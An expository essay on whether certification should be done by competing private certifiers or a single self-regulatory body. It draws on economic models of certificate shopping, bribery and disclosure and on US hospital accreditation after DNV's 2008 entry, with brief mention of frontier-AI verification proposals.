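# Competing private certifiers or a single self-regulatory body

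## What a certifier does, and two ways to organise certification

In certification, an outside body checks a product, a firm or a service against a written standard and issues a finding that other people rely on. One of the most common certificates in the world is the small "UL" mark on electrical goods and building materials. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation, grants the mark after its engineers test a product for safety, and its inspectors also visit the factories. According to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014), the mark appears on some 22 billion items.

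UL began in 1895 with money from fire insurers, who were paying for the fires that kept destroying American city districts. That year its founder, the engineer William Henry Merrill, and a small staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Insurers later refused to cover buildings without UL-approved materials, local governments copied UL's standards into their building codes, and shoppers learned to look for the label. Few of these people could have repeated the tests. From 1916 UL's income came from fees paid by the manufacturers whose goods it judged. Most of the trouble with private certification arises because the people who rely on a certificate are not the ones who pay for it.

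Governments rely on private checking mainly because they have too few inspectors. In 2006, the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States, a little over 1%, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory (McAllister 2012, *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*). New York had the same problem with fraudulent kosher meat in the late 1930s, when there were sixteen city and state inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

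Private certification is also easier to fund. An agency depends on a legislature for its budget, while a private body can charge fees, and industries that resist public inspection will often pay for a certificate because it helps to sell the product. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines, the cake-mix maker, credited kosher certification with a 40 per cent rise in sales to ordinary customers within two months. By 2012 US agencies were relying on private checks for imported food, medical devices, mobile phones and much else, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. But private checks save agencies less money than they appear to. McAllister argues that the agency takes on the new task of "auditing the auditors", and an agency without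 enough money to inspect factories may not have enough to do that well.

### Certifiers, supervisors and three separate jobs

A *certifier* is a private body that checks a firm or product against a standard and issues a finding others rely on. A *supervisor* is the public agency that licenses certifiers, checks them and can remove them. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) supervises laboratories that test electrical equipment used at work. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a laboratory seeking recognition must show, among other things, that it can test to the relevant standards and that it carries out follow-up inspections.

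*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister 2014) sets out the terms that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses for assessment. When a manufacturer tests its own goods, that is first-party assessment, and when a customer tests them, it is second-party assessment. Certification is always done by a third party, which neither supplies nor uses what it certifies. Unlike a single test, certification includes *surveillance*, meaning repeated checks that keep the certificate valid as production continues. *Accreditation* is a finding that the certifier itself is competent, and the accrediting body may also be private. A certifier is "independent" in the sense that it is neither supplier nor user, but it can still depend for its income on the firm it is judging.

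Regulation of any kind, public or private, involves three jobs, which McAllister separates:

- writing the standard;
- checking whether firms comply with it;
- punishing or correcting those that do not.

People tend to confuse writing the rules, checking compliance and imposing penalties, so a body that does one of them can easily get credit or blame for the others. In the European Union's carbon market, for example, the European Commission wrote the guidelines for reporting emissions. A private certifier, hired by the power station or factory, checks the yearly report. The national authority receives the certifier's opinion and keeps the power to impose penalties. If a false report goes unpunished, the certifier or the authority could be at fault, and the remedy depends on which.

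A scheme can also leave a job undone. Responsible Care is a safety and environmental code that chemical industry associations run in more than fifty countries. It has a written standard and thousands of participating companies, but the associations generally do not require outside audits. In 25 years they had rarely, if ever, withdrawn a company's status. Without audits, there is no way to tell whether this is because companies complied or because nobody checked.

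Checking is hard to separate from punishing when the law forbids the sale of a product without a certificate. A certifier that refuses a certificate then in effect bans the product, even though it has no formal power to punish anybody. Its decisions have public force, although a private client pays for them.

### The two designs

Under the first design, a government licenses several certifiers and firms choose among them. The firm being checked usually hires and pays the certifier, an arrangement known as *client pays*. The certifiers do the checking, while the government punishes violations and often sets the standard. Fathom, a group that promotes this design for artificial intelligence, sees the separation of roles as its merit. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three different entities.

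The other design gives the work to one *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a supervisor. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists its main features as compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the body does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A broker can appeal a FINRA decision to the Commission and then to a federal court, but cannot take the matter to a competing regulator. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

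Thomas argues for an SRO over an agency because Congress has repeatedly granted SROs advantages such as industry fees, high salaries and faster rule-making, and has never granted an agency all of them. He concedes that Congress could do so in principle. The argument rests on American legislative habits, so it has less force in a country whose agencies already charge fees and pay well.

The two designs differ in more than the number of bodies, because licensed certifiers typically do one of the three jobs and an SRO does all three. So if an SRO turns out stricter or laxer than a set of competing certifiers, the cause may be the lack of rivals or the fact that the same people write and enforce the rules. Mixed arrangements help to separate these two explanations. The Forest Stewardship Council, whose label marks timber from well-managed forests, writes a single standard, and 33 accredited certifiers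 were checking forests against it in 2013. A government could instead write the standard and have one certifier do all the checking.

The choice between competing certifiers and a single body became a practical question for frontier AI (the most capable AI models) in 2026, after the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic disable a new model. By Thomas's account, this improvised approach satisfied neither the developers nor, apparently, the government. In September, California enacted criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to check AI systems (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). At the time, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring a single self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

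### Three things "competition" can mean

Arguments about competition between certifiers often go wrong because the word covers three different contests, each with a different judge.

In *rivalry for clients*, the kind of competition most people have in mind, several certifiers apply the same standard and the firms that need certificates choose among them. A certifier wins work by being cheap, quick or pleasant to deal with, and possibly by being lenient.

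In *rivalry for a government licence*, the supervisor judges the certifiers. If the licence is open to anyone who qualifies, as OSHA's recognition is, applicants only have to meet a threshold, so there is little competition at this stage. If the government grants one licence, or a few, for a fixed term, applicants have to convince the supervisor that they are better than their rivals. This allows competition even when there is only one certifier. A certifier with an exclusive licence does not need to please its clients, but it will want the supervisor to renew the licence.

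*Rivalry between standards* occurs when certifiers offer different tests under different labels, and the people who read the labels judge the standards. Kosher certification works partly like this. Most American agencies follow common rules, while some apply looser or stricter ones to suit particular groups of customers. Two honest certifiers can then reach opposite verdicts on the same jar of pickles without either making a mistake. The danger is that some customers do not know the labels differ.

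These contests can conflict. UL competed with other laboratories for manufacturers' business, but its label was worth paying for only while insurers trusted it. How much a certifier fears losing the trust of those who rely on it, compared with losing the client, depends on how the scheme is designed.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

The following questions bring out most of what matters in that construction.

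1. **Who writes the standard?** A certifier that writes its own standard can relax the text, where others may notice. A certifier that applies someone else's can relax only its testing, which is harder to see. The written standards are not always the weak spot. Ross Cheit, a political scientist whose work Lytton draws on, studied standards that UL and other organisations wrote in the 1970s and 1980s and found most of them reasonable. The bad ones were more often too strict than too lax.

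2. **Who chooses the certifier?** It may be the client, the supervisor or a lottery. Only a client that chooses can go looking for an easy judge.

3. **Who pays?** This is a separate matter from choosing. A firm can pay into a common fund while the supervisor decides which certifier comes to visit. The form of payment matters too. UL charged the same for a product that failed as for one that passed, and the Orthodox Union, the largest American kosher certifier, pays its inspectors fixed salaries so that no inspector's income hangs on a verdict.

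4. **Who checks the certifier?** McAllister's 2012 article asks for rules on who may serve, how clients select them and how they carry out the work. Reviewing paperwork is the mild version. A *backcheck* is tougher: someone else tests a sample of the cases the certifier has already judged, without relying on the certifier's results. UL built a review into its own procedure by requiring approval of test results from a council of people with no commercial interest in the devices.

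5. **Do failures become visible in time?** Fire insurers had a strong reason to notice when approved goods burned, since they paid for the damage. Nothing about the look of a cut of meat shows whether it is kosher, and in 1925 New York City's own market officials estimated that 40 per cent of the meat sold there as kosher was not. At the Peanut Corporation of America, a private auditor awarded a "superior" rating shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents and holes in the roof.

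The peanut company's rating was a *false pass*, a certificate given to something that does not meet the standard. It shows that the certifier failed but not why, and people often treat two different explanations as one.

### Shopping and racing

In *certificate shopping*, a client goes to the certifier most likely to pass it, or tries several and shows only the best result. This requires only that certifiers differ, which they always will to some extent. One laboratory may read an ambiguous clause generously, another may have a less experienced inspector, and a product close to the limit may pass one test and fail the next. Even if every certifier is honest and keeps its standards fixed, the certificates in circulation will still lean towards the lenient judgments.

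In a *race to laxity*, certifiers lower their standards to win or keep clients, rivals see business leaving and do the same, and the general level of standards falls. A race requires certifiers to respond to one another, not just to have different standards. Lytton describes two ways certifiers lower their standards, cutting the cost of inspections and easing the demands on clients. They can cut inspection costs without intending to deceive anyone. An observer who followed a major firm's audits of Asian garment factories found short visits and too few interviews, a pattern McAllister's 2014 article links to pressure on costs.

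Shopping can go on for years without a race if certifiers cannot tell why clients leave, or if they refuse to loosen their standards. A race can also happen with hardly any clients moving, because the threat to leave may be enough. With shopping alone, a certifier treats similar cases as it always did, but the mix of clients who come to it changes. In a race, the same certifier starts passing cases it would once have failed, typically after a rival appears. Telling the two apart requires either two verdicts on the same case or a comparison of one certifier's verdicts over time, and a single scandal provides neither.

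The remedies also differ. A rule that clients must disclose every certifier they approached would expose shopping, but would do little if all certifiers had become laxer. Equal fees for a pass and a fail, as at UL, remove the reward for passing the product being tested, but not the fear that a manufacturer whose product fails will send its next one to another laboratory.

Competition can also make certifiers stricter. Lytton argues that this happened to UL and the Orthodox Union, because each sold itself as the reliable choice and had a brand to protect. The Orthodox Union certifies half a million products, and each year its legal department investigates about 500 doubtful uses of its symbol and acts on about 50. These are the agency's own figures and cover only the cases it noticed, so they give a minimum for the error rate. Both organisations also dominated their fields. The Orthodox Union's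 symbol is on more than two-thirds of the kosher-certified items in American supermarkets, and a certifier of that size has far more to lose from one bad verdict than a small newcomer looking for its first clients.

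## Why competition can lower standards, and why monopoly can too

The simplest case is certificate shopping among honest certifiers. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes a bad product 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If a manufacturer takes a bad product to three certifiers, the chance that all of them refuse it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 27 per cent. With five certifiers, it is about 41 per cent.

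The effect on people who rely on certificates depends on how many products are bad. Suppose one in five is bad, and each test passes nine in ten good products and one in ten bad ones. If every manufacturer gets one try, 2.7 per cent of certificates go to bad products. If every manufacturer can try up to five times, 9.3 per cent do. Makers of good products also benefit from more tries, because a single certifier would wrongly refuse one in ten good products, while almost all would pass within five tries.

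Fees put some limit on shopping among certifiers. Each new try on a bad product has a one-in-ten chance of success, so it is worth the fee only if a pass is worth more than ten times as much. That may rule out a second attempt for a cheap product, but the fee hardly matters for a very valuable one.

The 41 per cent figure is too high if certifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as they will if they use similar tests. The middle column below assumes that 5 per cent of bad products have a flaw that no certifier's test can detect, and that certifiers' other mistakes are unrelated. A single certifier still wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad products.

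| Certifiers tried | Mistakes unrelated | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |

If certifiers all make the same mistakes, applicants gain nothing by shopping among them. But a second certifier also cannot serve as a check on the first, because it will miss the same flaws.

A rule that manufacturers must disclose earlier failures lets people judge a pass against the product's whole record. Suppose a product has passed one test and failed four. A bad product tested five times gets that record about a third of the time, and a good one less than once in two thousand, so anyone who sees the record has strong reason to doubt the pass. The rule has no effect, however, if the law lets a product go on sale with a single pass and nobody looks at the failures.

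In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp argued that credit ratings, which grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, became inflated in the 2000s because the rated assets had become more complex. Bond issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, so that practice alone couldn't explain the timing. In their model, each agency's forecast is unbiased, but issuers can disclose selectively by choosing which forecast to publish. Suppose two agencies are each equally likely, independently, to value an asset too high or too low by some amount. The higher forecast is too high three times in four, so on average it is too high by half that amount. If the error is $1, the average bias is 50 cents, and the issuer gains little by choosing between forecasts. If the asset is hard to value and the error is $20, the bias is $10. An investor who knew that the issuer had picked the higher forecast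 could subtract the $10, so the argument also requires some investors who don't make this correction.

### When a false pass pays

Competition can start a race to lower standards only if lowering them is profitable. A certifier will stay honest if it expects to lose more in future profit from a false pass than it gains from it.

Suppose a certifier earns $1 million of profit a year from a client and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). The client's future business is then worth $9 million today ($0.9 million + $0.81 million + $0.729 million and so on). If a false pass has a 30 per cent chance of coming to light, and exposure would end that business, the expected loss is $2.7 million, so a smaller bribe is not worth taking. If a rival then arrives, fees fall and the profit halves, the limit drops to $1.35 million, and the certifier will accept some bribes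 it would have turned down before.

The most common bribe is probably the client's own future business rather than cash. Suppose each client is worth $9 million to a certifier, and one threatens to go elsewhere if it is refused. A certifier with only that client loses the full $9 million by being honest, while a false pass gives it a 70 per cent chance of keeping the money, so it will give in. A certifier with ten clients would lose all of them if it were exposed. Refusing leaves it with nine clients worth $81 million, while giving in leaves it with a 70 per cent chance of keeping all ten, worth $63 million on average. With these numbers, a certifier needs at least four clients for refusing to be more profitable.

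A client's threat to take its business elsewhere only works if there is another certifier. A certifier with an exclusive licence can therefore resist any bribe below $2.7 million, even if it has only one client.

### Reputation and the case for one certifier

Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2004) models this reasoning in full. In each period a new manufacturer arrives with one product, and only the manufacturer knows its quality. The certifier can test the product and report the truth for a fee, or offer the top grade for a bribe without testing. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and if the certificate was false they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the largest bribe a manufacturer would pay. This is the calculation above with a 100 per cent chance of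 exposure.

Honesty is easier to maintain if one certifier does all the work, because it then has the most future profit to lose. In the model, if tests cost nothing and bribes reach the certifier in full, a single certifier can be honest with a discount factor of about 0.85 or more, while two certifiers that split the work equally each need about 0.92. If a period is a year, a single certifier stays honest at interest rates up to about 17 per cent, and two certifiers only up to about 9 per cent.

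Strausz also found that honesty may require a higher fee than an ordinary monopolist would choose. A high fee leaves more decent products uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified goods, so the maker of a bad product gains less from a false certificate. In practice, the effect seems very small. With the same numbers as before, the monopolist's usual fee supports honesty at discount factors above 0.857, and the best possible fee lowers that threshold only to 0.854.

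Price competition in this model ends with one certifier. Rivals undercut each other until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers still believe them, and at that fee a certifier needs the whole market to have enough to lose to stay honest. The surviving certifier charges that fee because rivals are ready to replace it, and a body with a legal monopoly has no such rivals. So I think the result supports a narrower conclusion than giving one body the job by law, though it is sometimes read that way.

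The same model gives a reason to use outside certifiers instead of letting manufacturers vouch for themselves. If ten manufacturers take turns to sell, each one's next sale is far off, so each has little to lose by lying now. With the numbers used above, they would need a discount factor of 0.96 to be honest on their own. A certifier that works for all ten earns future profit from all of them but can take a bribe from only one at a time. Strausz describes this as a gain from specialisation, which arises only with three or more manufacturers.

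The gain shrinks if a certifier can cheat on all its clients at once. In the ten-client example, a certifier that cheats on one client risks $27 million. If it skimps on all ten, and one investigation would expose everything, it makes ten times as much from cheating but still risks only $27 million, or $2.7 million per client. One of Strausz's examples is a German laboratory that had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), after which the government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002. The laboratory seems to have been mainly trying to cut costs.

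Specialisation also builds technical expertise, but it is less clear whether this favours competing certifiers or a single body. In a large market, competing certifiers can each concentrate on one type of product and become very good at it. In a small market, splitting the work means that each certifier sees fewer cases and several have to buy the same equipment.

Strausz applies the theory to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had allegedly received lucrative side contracts in return for favourable reports. Strausz points out that the law reduced the future income an auditor would lose by being caught, so it may have made dishonesty more tempting. But the separation also removes one way of paying the bribe, so overall it could make auditors either more or less honest.

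### Two raters and trusting investors

Everyone in Strausz's model understands the certifier's incentives. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) instead includes both sophisticated investors and trusting ones, who take every rating at face value. The rating agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal before deciding whether to pay for it, so nobody buys a bad rating. The agency inflates its ratings if the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation.

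Their main result is that one honest agency does better than two, even though two ratings contain more information than one. Suppose each agency is right 80 per cent of the time. A bad investment then has a 20 per cent chance of a good rating from one agency and a 36 per cent chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer publishes the good rating, hides the other and sets a high price for the trusting investors. Sophisticated investors stay away, and the information in the second rating is not used. The result depends on there being enough trusting investors, because issuers would not shop for ratings if all investors were sophisticated.

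Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, and inflated ratings are worse than none, whether they come from one agency or two. The model has no simple answer to which arrangement is more likely to produce inflation. A first good rating is worth more to an issuer than a second, so a single agency can charge more for a false one, but it also has more to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, to work out the reputational damage instead of assuming it, these effects cancelled and the single agency always came out ahead. Two periods is a very short time to study reputation, though. They also mention that investors who catch one of two agencies lying may turn to the other, an option they lack with a monopolist, but the model leaves this out.

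The most useful finding for policy is that a small rule change, requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies, ends shopping and removes the reward for inflating, because the agencies get paid whatever they report. Investors get both ratings, and the outcome is as good as the agencies' accuracy allows. In this model, the harm comes from letting the client choose which ratings to buy, not from having two agencies.

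Another remedy is to make issuers pay in advance and require agencies to publish every rating. This also removes both problems, but an agency that is paid whatever it finds has little reason to work hard. In the extreme case it would do no real analysis, issuers would foresee this, and the market for ratings would break down. Bolton and colleagues therefore argue that someone must also oversee the agencies' methods.

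Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a flat fee also leads a certifier to make its certificates vaguer if it is free to design them. Sellers of poor products won't pay much for a certificate that shows exactly how poor those products are, so the certifier groups these products with better ones. In the paper's model, this vagueness does not reduce trade, but it would matter to a safety regulator who wanted the details.

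### What a monopolist leaves out

The models so far concern whether certificates are true, but a true certificate can still tell buyers almost nothing, and monopoly does badly on this count. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a range of settings a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

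An extreme example shows how a monopoly can lower standards. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and only the sellers know what each one is worth. Without certification, buyers pay the average, $50. Now a single certifier sells certificates for just under $50 without testing anything. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, practically every seller has to buy one. Sellers then receive $50 and hand nearly all of it to the certifier, while buyers know no more than before. The buyers' assumption turns out to be correct, because only sellers of worthless products go without a certificate.

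Then a rival offers a genuine test for $20. The seller of a $90 product can now make $70 instead of almost nothing, and everyone whose product is worth more than $20 has a reason to switch. The products still sold with blank certificates are worth $10 on average, so the first certifier can no longer charge much. Lizzeri showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

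*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers who are unsure how good their own product is. This seems closer to most safety testing, where the aim is often to find flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about. The paper finds that a monopoly certifier reveals everything the sellers already know. It can do this without any tests by offering certificates at different prices, because the price a seller pays shows how confident it is. But the monopolist does less new testing than is best for society, even if tests are free. If it offered a real test cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident sellers would want that deal too, since they expect to do well, and the certifier would have to give up some profit to keep them on the expensive one.

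In the main numerical example, trade creates a value of 1/4 when buyers learn nothing, 1/3 when they learn what sellers know, and 1/2 when tests reveal true quality. The most profitable scheme involves no testing, so a third of the possible value is lost.

Other models weaken the case against monopoly. In *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, Quesada and Peyrache (2003) found that if buyers dislike risk, a monopolist will fully disclose the quality of every product above some threshold. In *A monopolistic market for certification*, Albano and Lizzeri (1997) let producers choose the quality of their products. They found that the market is more efficient with a monopoly certifier than with none, although the certifier's signals are noisy and quality is lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

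Competition doesn't always produce detailed certificates. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2006 model of corporate governance ratings in which competition can reduce disclosure even with truthful raters and rational investors.

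These results are hard to weigh against those on shopping and bribery because the models hold different things fixed. Pollrich and Strausz classify the earlier models by whether the certifier can choose what to disclose. In Lizzeri's model it can, but it never lies. In those of Strausz, Bolton and colleagues, and Skreta and Veldkamp, the form of the certificate is fixed. So the models that favour competition mostly leave out dishonesty, while those that favour monopoly leave out vagueness. I don't know of any of these models that settles how the two problems would trade off.

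Monopoly also has more familiar drawbacks. In Strausz's basic model, where tests are free, a monopolist sets its fee so high that only half of manufacturers get certified. A client with a launch date has no alternative if the only certifier is slow. An industry that wants to influence certification has only one body to target. If that body goes wrong, the supervisor will find it hard to remove, because nobody can be certified until there is a replacement.

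A supervisor with only one certifier also has nothing to compare it with. If two certifiers have similar clients and one passes 95 per cent while the other passes 80, the supervisor should investigate the difference. With one certifier, a 95 per cent pass rate could mean excellent products or careless tests, and the supervisor would have to pay for backchecks to find out which.

### Choosing a friendly certifier

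*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) suggests that a client may pick a friendly certifier because its product is strong. In the model, the sponsor of an idea, such as a technical standard, needs to persuade users to adopt it. The sponsor chooses among certifiers that differ in how sympathetic they are to sponsors, and it can also make concessions to users. Sponsors of attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less, because users are already inclined to adopt a strong standard. The sponsor of a weak standard needs a tougher certifier's approval to persuade them.

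*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, provides some evidence for this. It found that better standards tend to go to organisations that are friendlier to sponsors, and that these organisations ask for fewer concessions.

Lerner and Tirole's model gives little support for regulating a sponsor's choice of certifier. They conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes things worse when the standard is attractive. If there are few certifiers, a sponsor may have to concede more than it would like, which benefits users. But these results depend on users knowing how friendly each certifier is to sponsors and being free to reject the standard. Neither condition holds if the law treats every licensed certifier's approval as equivalent and the people at risk from a product are not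 the ones who choose it.

### What decides which effect wins

The effect of competition depends largely on how the certificate is used. If buyers can tell certifiers apart and will pay more for a label they trust, a lax or vague certifier loses business to a better one. If a law requires a certificate but accepts one from any licensed body, a lax certificate counts as much as a strict one, as it would with a trusting investor, and certifiers need to please only their clients. Competition is then much more dangerous, unless the supervisor checks the certifiers itself.

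Who assigns the work also matters. If the supervisor chooses which certifier checks which firm, firms cannot shop around or threaten to leave, and the supervisor can still compare certifiers with each other. Requiring two certificates, as in the model of Bolton and colleagues, has a similar effect. Both arrangements keep some of the advantages of having several certifiers, but they duplicate costs and leave less work for each certifier.

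The chance of exposure may be the most important factor, because without it reputation doesn't deter false passes under either design. In the earlier example, if only 1 per cent of false passes came to light, the largest bribe a certifier would refuse would fall from $2.7 million to $90,000 per client. Halving the profit would lower it to $45,000, but $90,000 is already too little to protect a certificate for a valuable product. In a case like this, I would worry more about backchecks than about the number of certifiers.

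The chance of exposure also determines how many clients a competing certifier needs to stand up to one that threatens to leave. If all clients are worth the same, and exposure would cause the certifier to lose them all, it needs more clients than one divided by the chance of exposure. That means at least four clients if the chance is 30 per cent, and at least eleven if it is 10 per cent. If backchecks raised the chance to 50 per cent, three would be enough. An industry with only a handful of firms would not have enough for several competing certifiers to have eleven clients each, but there might be enough for three each.

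## Hospital accreditation in the United States after DNV's entry in 2008

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays a hospital only if the hospital meets federal health and safety rules called the conditions of participation. To show that it does, a hospital can be inspected by a state agency on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme. Or it can pay a private accreditor that CMS has approved, and CMS then treats the accredited hospital as meeting the conditions, which is known as "deeming". Despite its name, hospital accreditation is a form of certification.

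In the 2021 fiscal year, 3,503 of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare (82 per cent) relied on a private accreditor, compared with 5 per cent of dialysis centres, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). One attraction of accreditation is speed, because CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to newcomers that could use an accreditor instead. Accreditors must inspect without warning at least every three years, while state agencies typically inspect every three to five years, depending on their budgets.

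CMS approves an accreditor only if its standards meet or exceed Medicare's and its inspections are comparable to the government's own. Because accreditors cannot drop any of Medicare's requirements, one that wants to please hospitals by being lenient has to do so during inspections.

### The Joint Commission's special status

For over forty years, the Joint Commission, a private body, did not need CMS's approval to accredit hospitals, because the Medicare Act of 1965 itself accepted its accreditation as proof that a hospital qualified for Medicare. By 2003 more than 80 per cent of hospitals were using it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). The American Osteopathic Association ran a much smaller programme that did need approval. CMS therefore had little power over the accreditor that most hospitals used.

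GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) showed how much the Joint Commission was missing. CMS had been sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals that the Joint Commission had recently accredited. When the inspectors found a deficiency, CMS considered whether it had probably existed at the time of the earlier visit. According to a trade newsletter, *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*, the sample covered 500 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed deficiencies in 123 of them, including poor infection control and inadequate protection against fire. AAPC, an association of medical billing specialists, reported that the Joint Commission had missed 78 per cent of the hospitals with deficiencies. These figures imply that about 158 hospitals had deficiencies and that the Joint Commission caught about 35.

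The Joint Commission replied that the hospitals in the study complied with 98 per cent of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). Both this figure and the 78 per cent can be right, because the 78 per cent measures how well the Joint Commission detected hospitals in breach. If each of the 500 hospitals faced 20 requirements, a 2 per cent failure rate would mean 200 failures out of 10,000, more than enough to put 158 hospitals in breach. The Joint Commission's stronger objection was that the inspections in the study took place before it introduced a new process in 2004.

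GAO recommended giving CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission that it had over other accreditors. Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status on 15 July 2008 (Crotty 2008, *DNV*). The Joint Commission had two years to adjust, and CMS first approved its hospital programme on 15 July 2010.

### DNV's different kind of inspection

On 26 September 2008 CMS approved DNV Healthcare to accredit hospitals. DNV Healthcare was part of Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company whose older business was certifying the condition of ships. It was the first new hospital accreditor in more than 30 years, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Medicare Grants DNV Healthcare Deeming Authority for U.S. Hospitals* (2008).

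DNV probably didn't need the 2008 law to enter the market, because every accreditor except the Joint Commission could already apply to CMS. CMS approved DNV only 73 days after the law, although it can take up to 210 days to review an application, and Dark Daily, a laboratory industry newsletter, reported that at least 22 American hospitals had already earned DNV's accreditation. The Joint Commission therefore gained a new competitor at almost the same time as CMS gained real authority over it, and either could be the cause of any later change in the Joint Commission's behaviour.

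DNV's programme combined Medicare's conditions with ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. ISO 9001 requires an organisation to document how it works, audit itself and correct what goes wrong, but it contains no medical rules. DNV was therefore competing partly on its standard, which went beyond Medicare's minimum requirements. It also visits hospitals every year, while the Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital that only wanted fewer inspections had no reason to choose DNV.

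CMS approved a fourth hospital accreditor, the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality (CIHQ), in 2013. In 2020 the programme that the osteopaths had founded passed to the Accreditation Commission for Health Care (ACHC). PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, gives the number of hospitals under each accreditor in the 2019 fiscal year:

| Accreditor | CMS approval dates from | Hospitals, 2019 | Share |
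|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | July 2010 (special status before) | 2,891 | 86.7% |
| DNV | September 2008 | 286 | 8.6% |
| Osteopathic programme (now ACHC) | February 2000 | 89 | 2.7% |
| CIHQ | July 2013 | 68 | 2.0% |

PSQH calls these figures inspections, but they add up to 3,334, almost exactly the 3,332 accredited hospitals that CMS counted that year.

DNV grew from a couple of dozen hospitals to almost three hundred in eleven years, but the Joint Commission still had ten times as many. The ratio seems to have stayed about the same since. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, counted 367 hospitals on DNV's list and 3,781 on the Joint Commission's, though these lists are not directly comparable with CMS's figures.

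Few hospitals leave their accreditor. In the 2021 fiscal year, 69 withdrew, about 2 per cent, including any that moved to state inspection. That was a pandemic year, so the normal rate may be higher. There is no sign that many hospitals shop around, though the threat of leaving may still influence accreditors.

### What second inspections found

After 2008, CMS continued to send state inspectors to newly accredited hospitals for backchecks called "validation surveys." A state team inspects the hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and CMS compares the two sets of findings. It counts only serious deficiencies, those that substantially limit the hospital's ability to give adequate care or that endanger patients. The accreditor fails the check if the state team finds a serious deficiency and the accreditor reported nothing comparable. The "disparity rate" is the share of checks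 the accreditor fails.

The rate for hospitals was 47 per cent in fiscal year 2018 and 42 per cent in fiscal year 2019, according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reported 46 per cent for 2016, up from 38 and 39 per cent in earlier years.

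These figures are lower than GAO's 78 per cent but represent a worse result. GAO's percentage covers only hospitals that had deficiencies, while the disparity rate covers every hospital that the state teams visited. Calculated the same way as the disparity rate, GAO's figure would be 123 out of 500, or about 25 per cent.

The new accreditors were too small to account for the whole increase. Even if the Joint Commission's three rivals had failed every check in 2019, the Joint Commission must have failed at least a third of its own to bring the average to 42 per cent, assuming state teams sampled hospitals in proportion to each accreditor's share. Its failure rate therefore seems to have risen since GAO's study. This is the best evidence that standards fell after 2008, but it is weak, because state inspectors may have become stricter or changed what they looked for. CMS may also have changed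 how it decides whether a deficiency already existed when the accreditor visited.

Comparing facility types gives little support to the idea that competition among accreditors was to blame. In 2019 the Joint Commission was the only approved accreditor of psychiatric hospitals, and the disparity rate there was 45 per cent, slightly higher than the 42 per cent for general hospitals, which had four accreditors. Home health agencies had three accreditors and a rate of only 8 per cent. Facility type seems to matter much more than the number of accreditors, perhaps because an agency that treats people at home has no hospital building to inspect for fire safety.

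The disparity rate is also a crude measure. A survey that missed one deficiency counts the same as a survey that missed ten. Conditions can change between the two visits, and the state team can be wrong. In the small sample of psychiatric hospitals that state teams visited in fiscal year 2020, CMS found that the disparities mostly concerned records and communication with patients, not the most dangerous failings.

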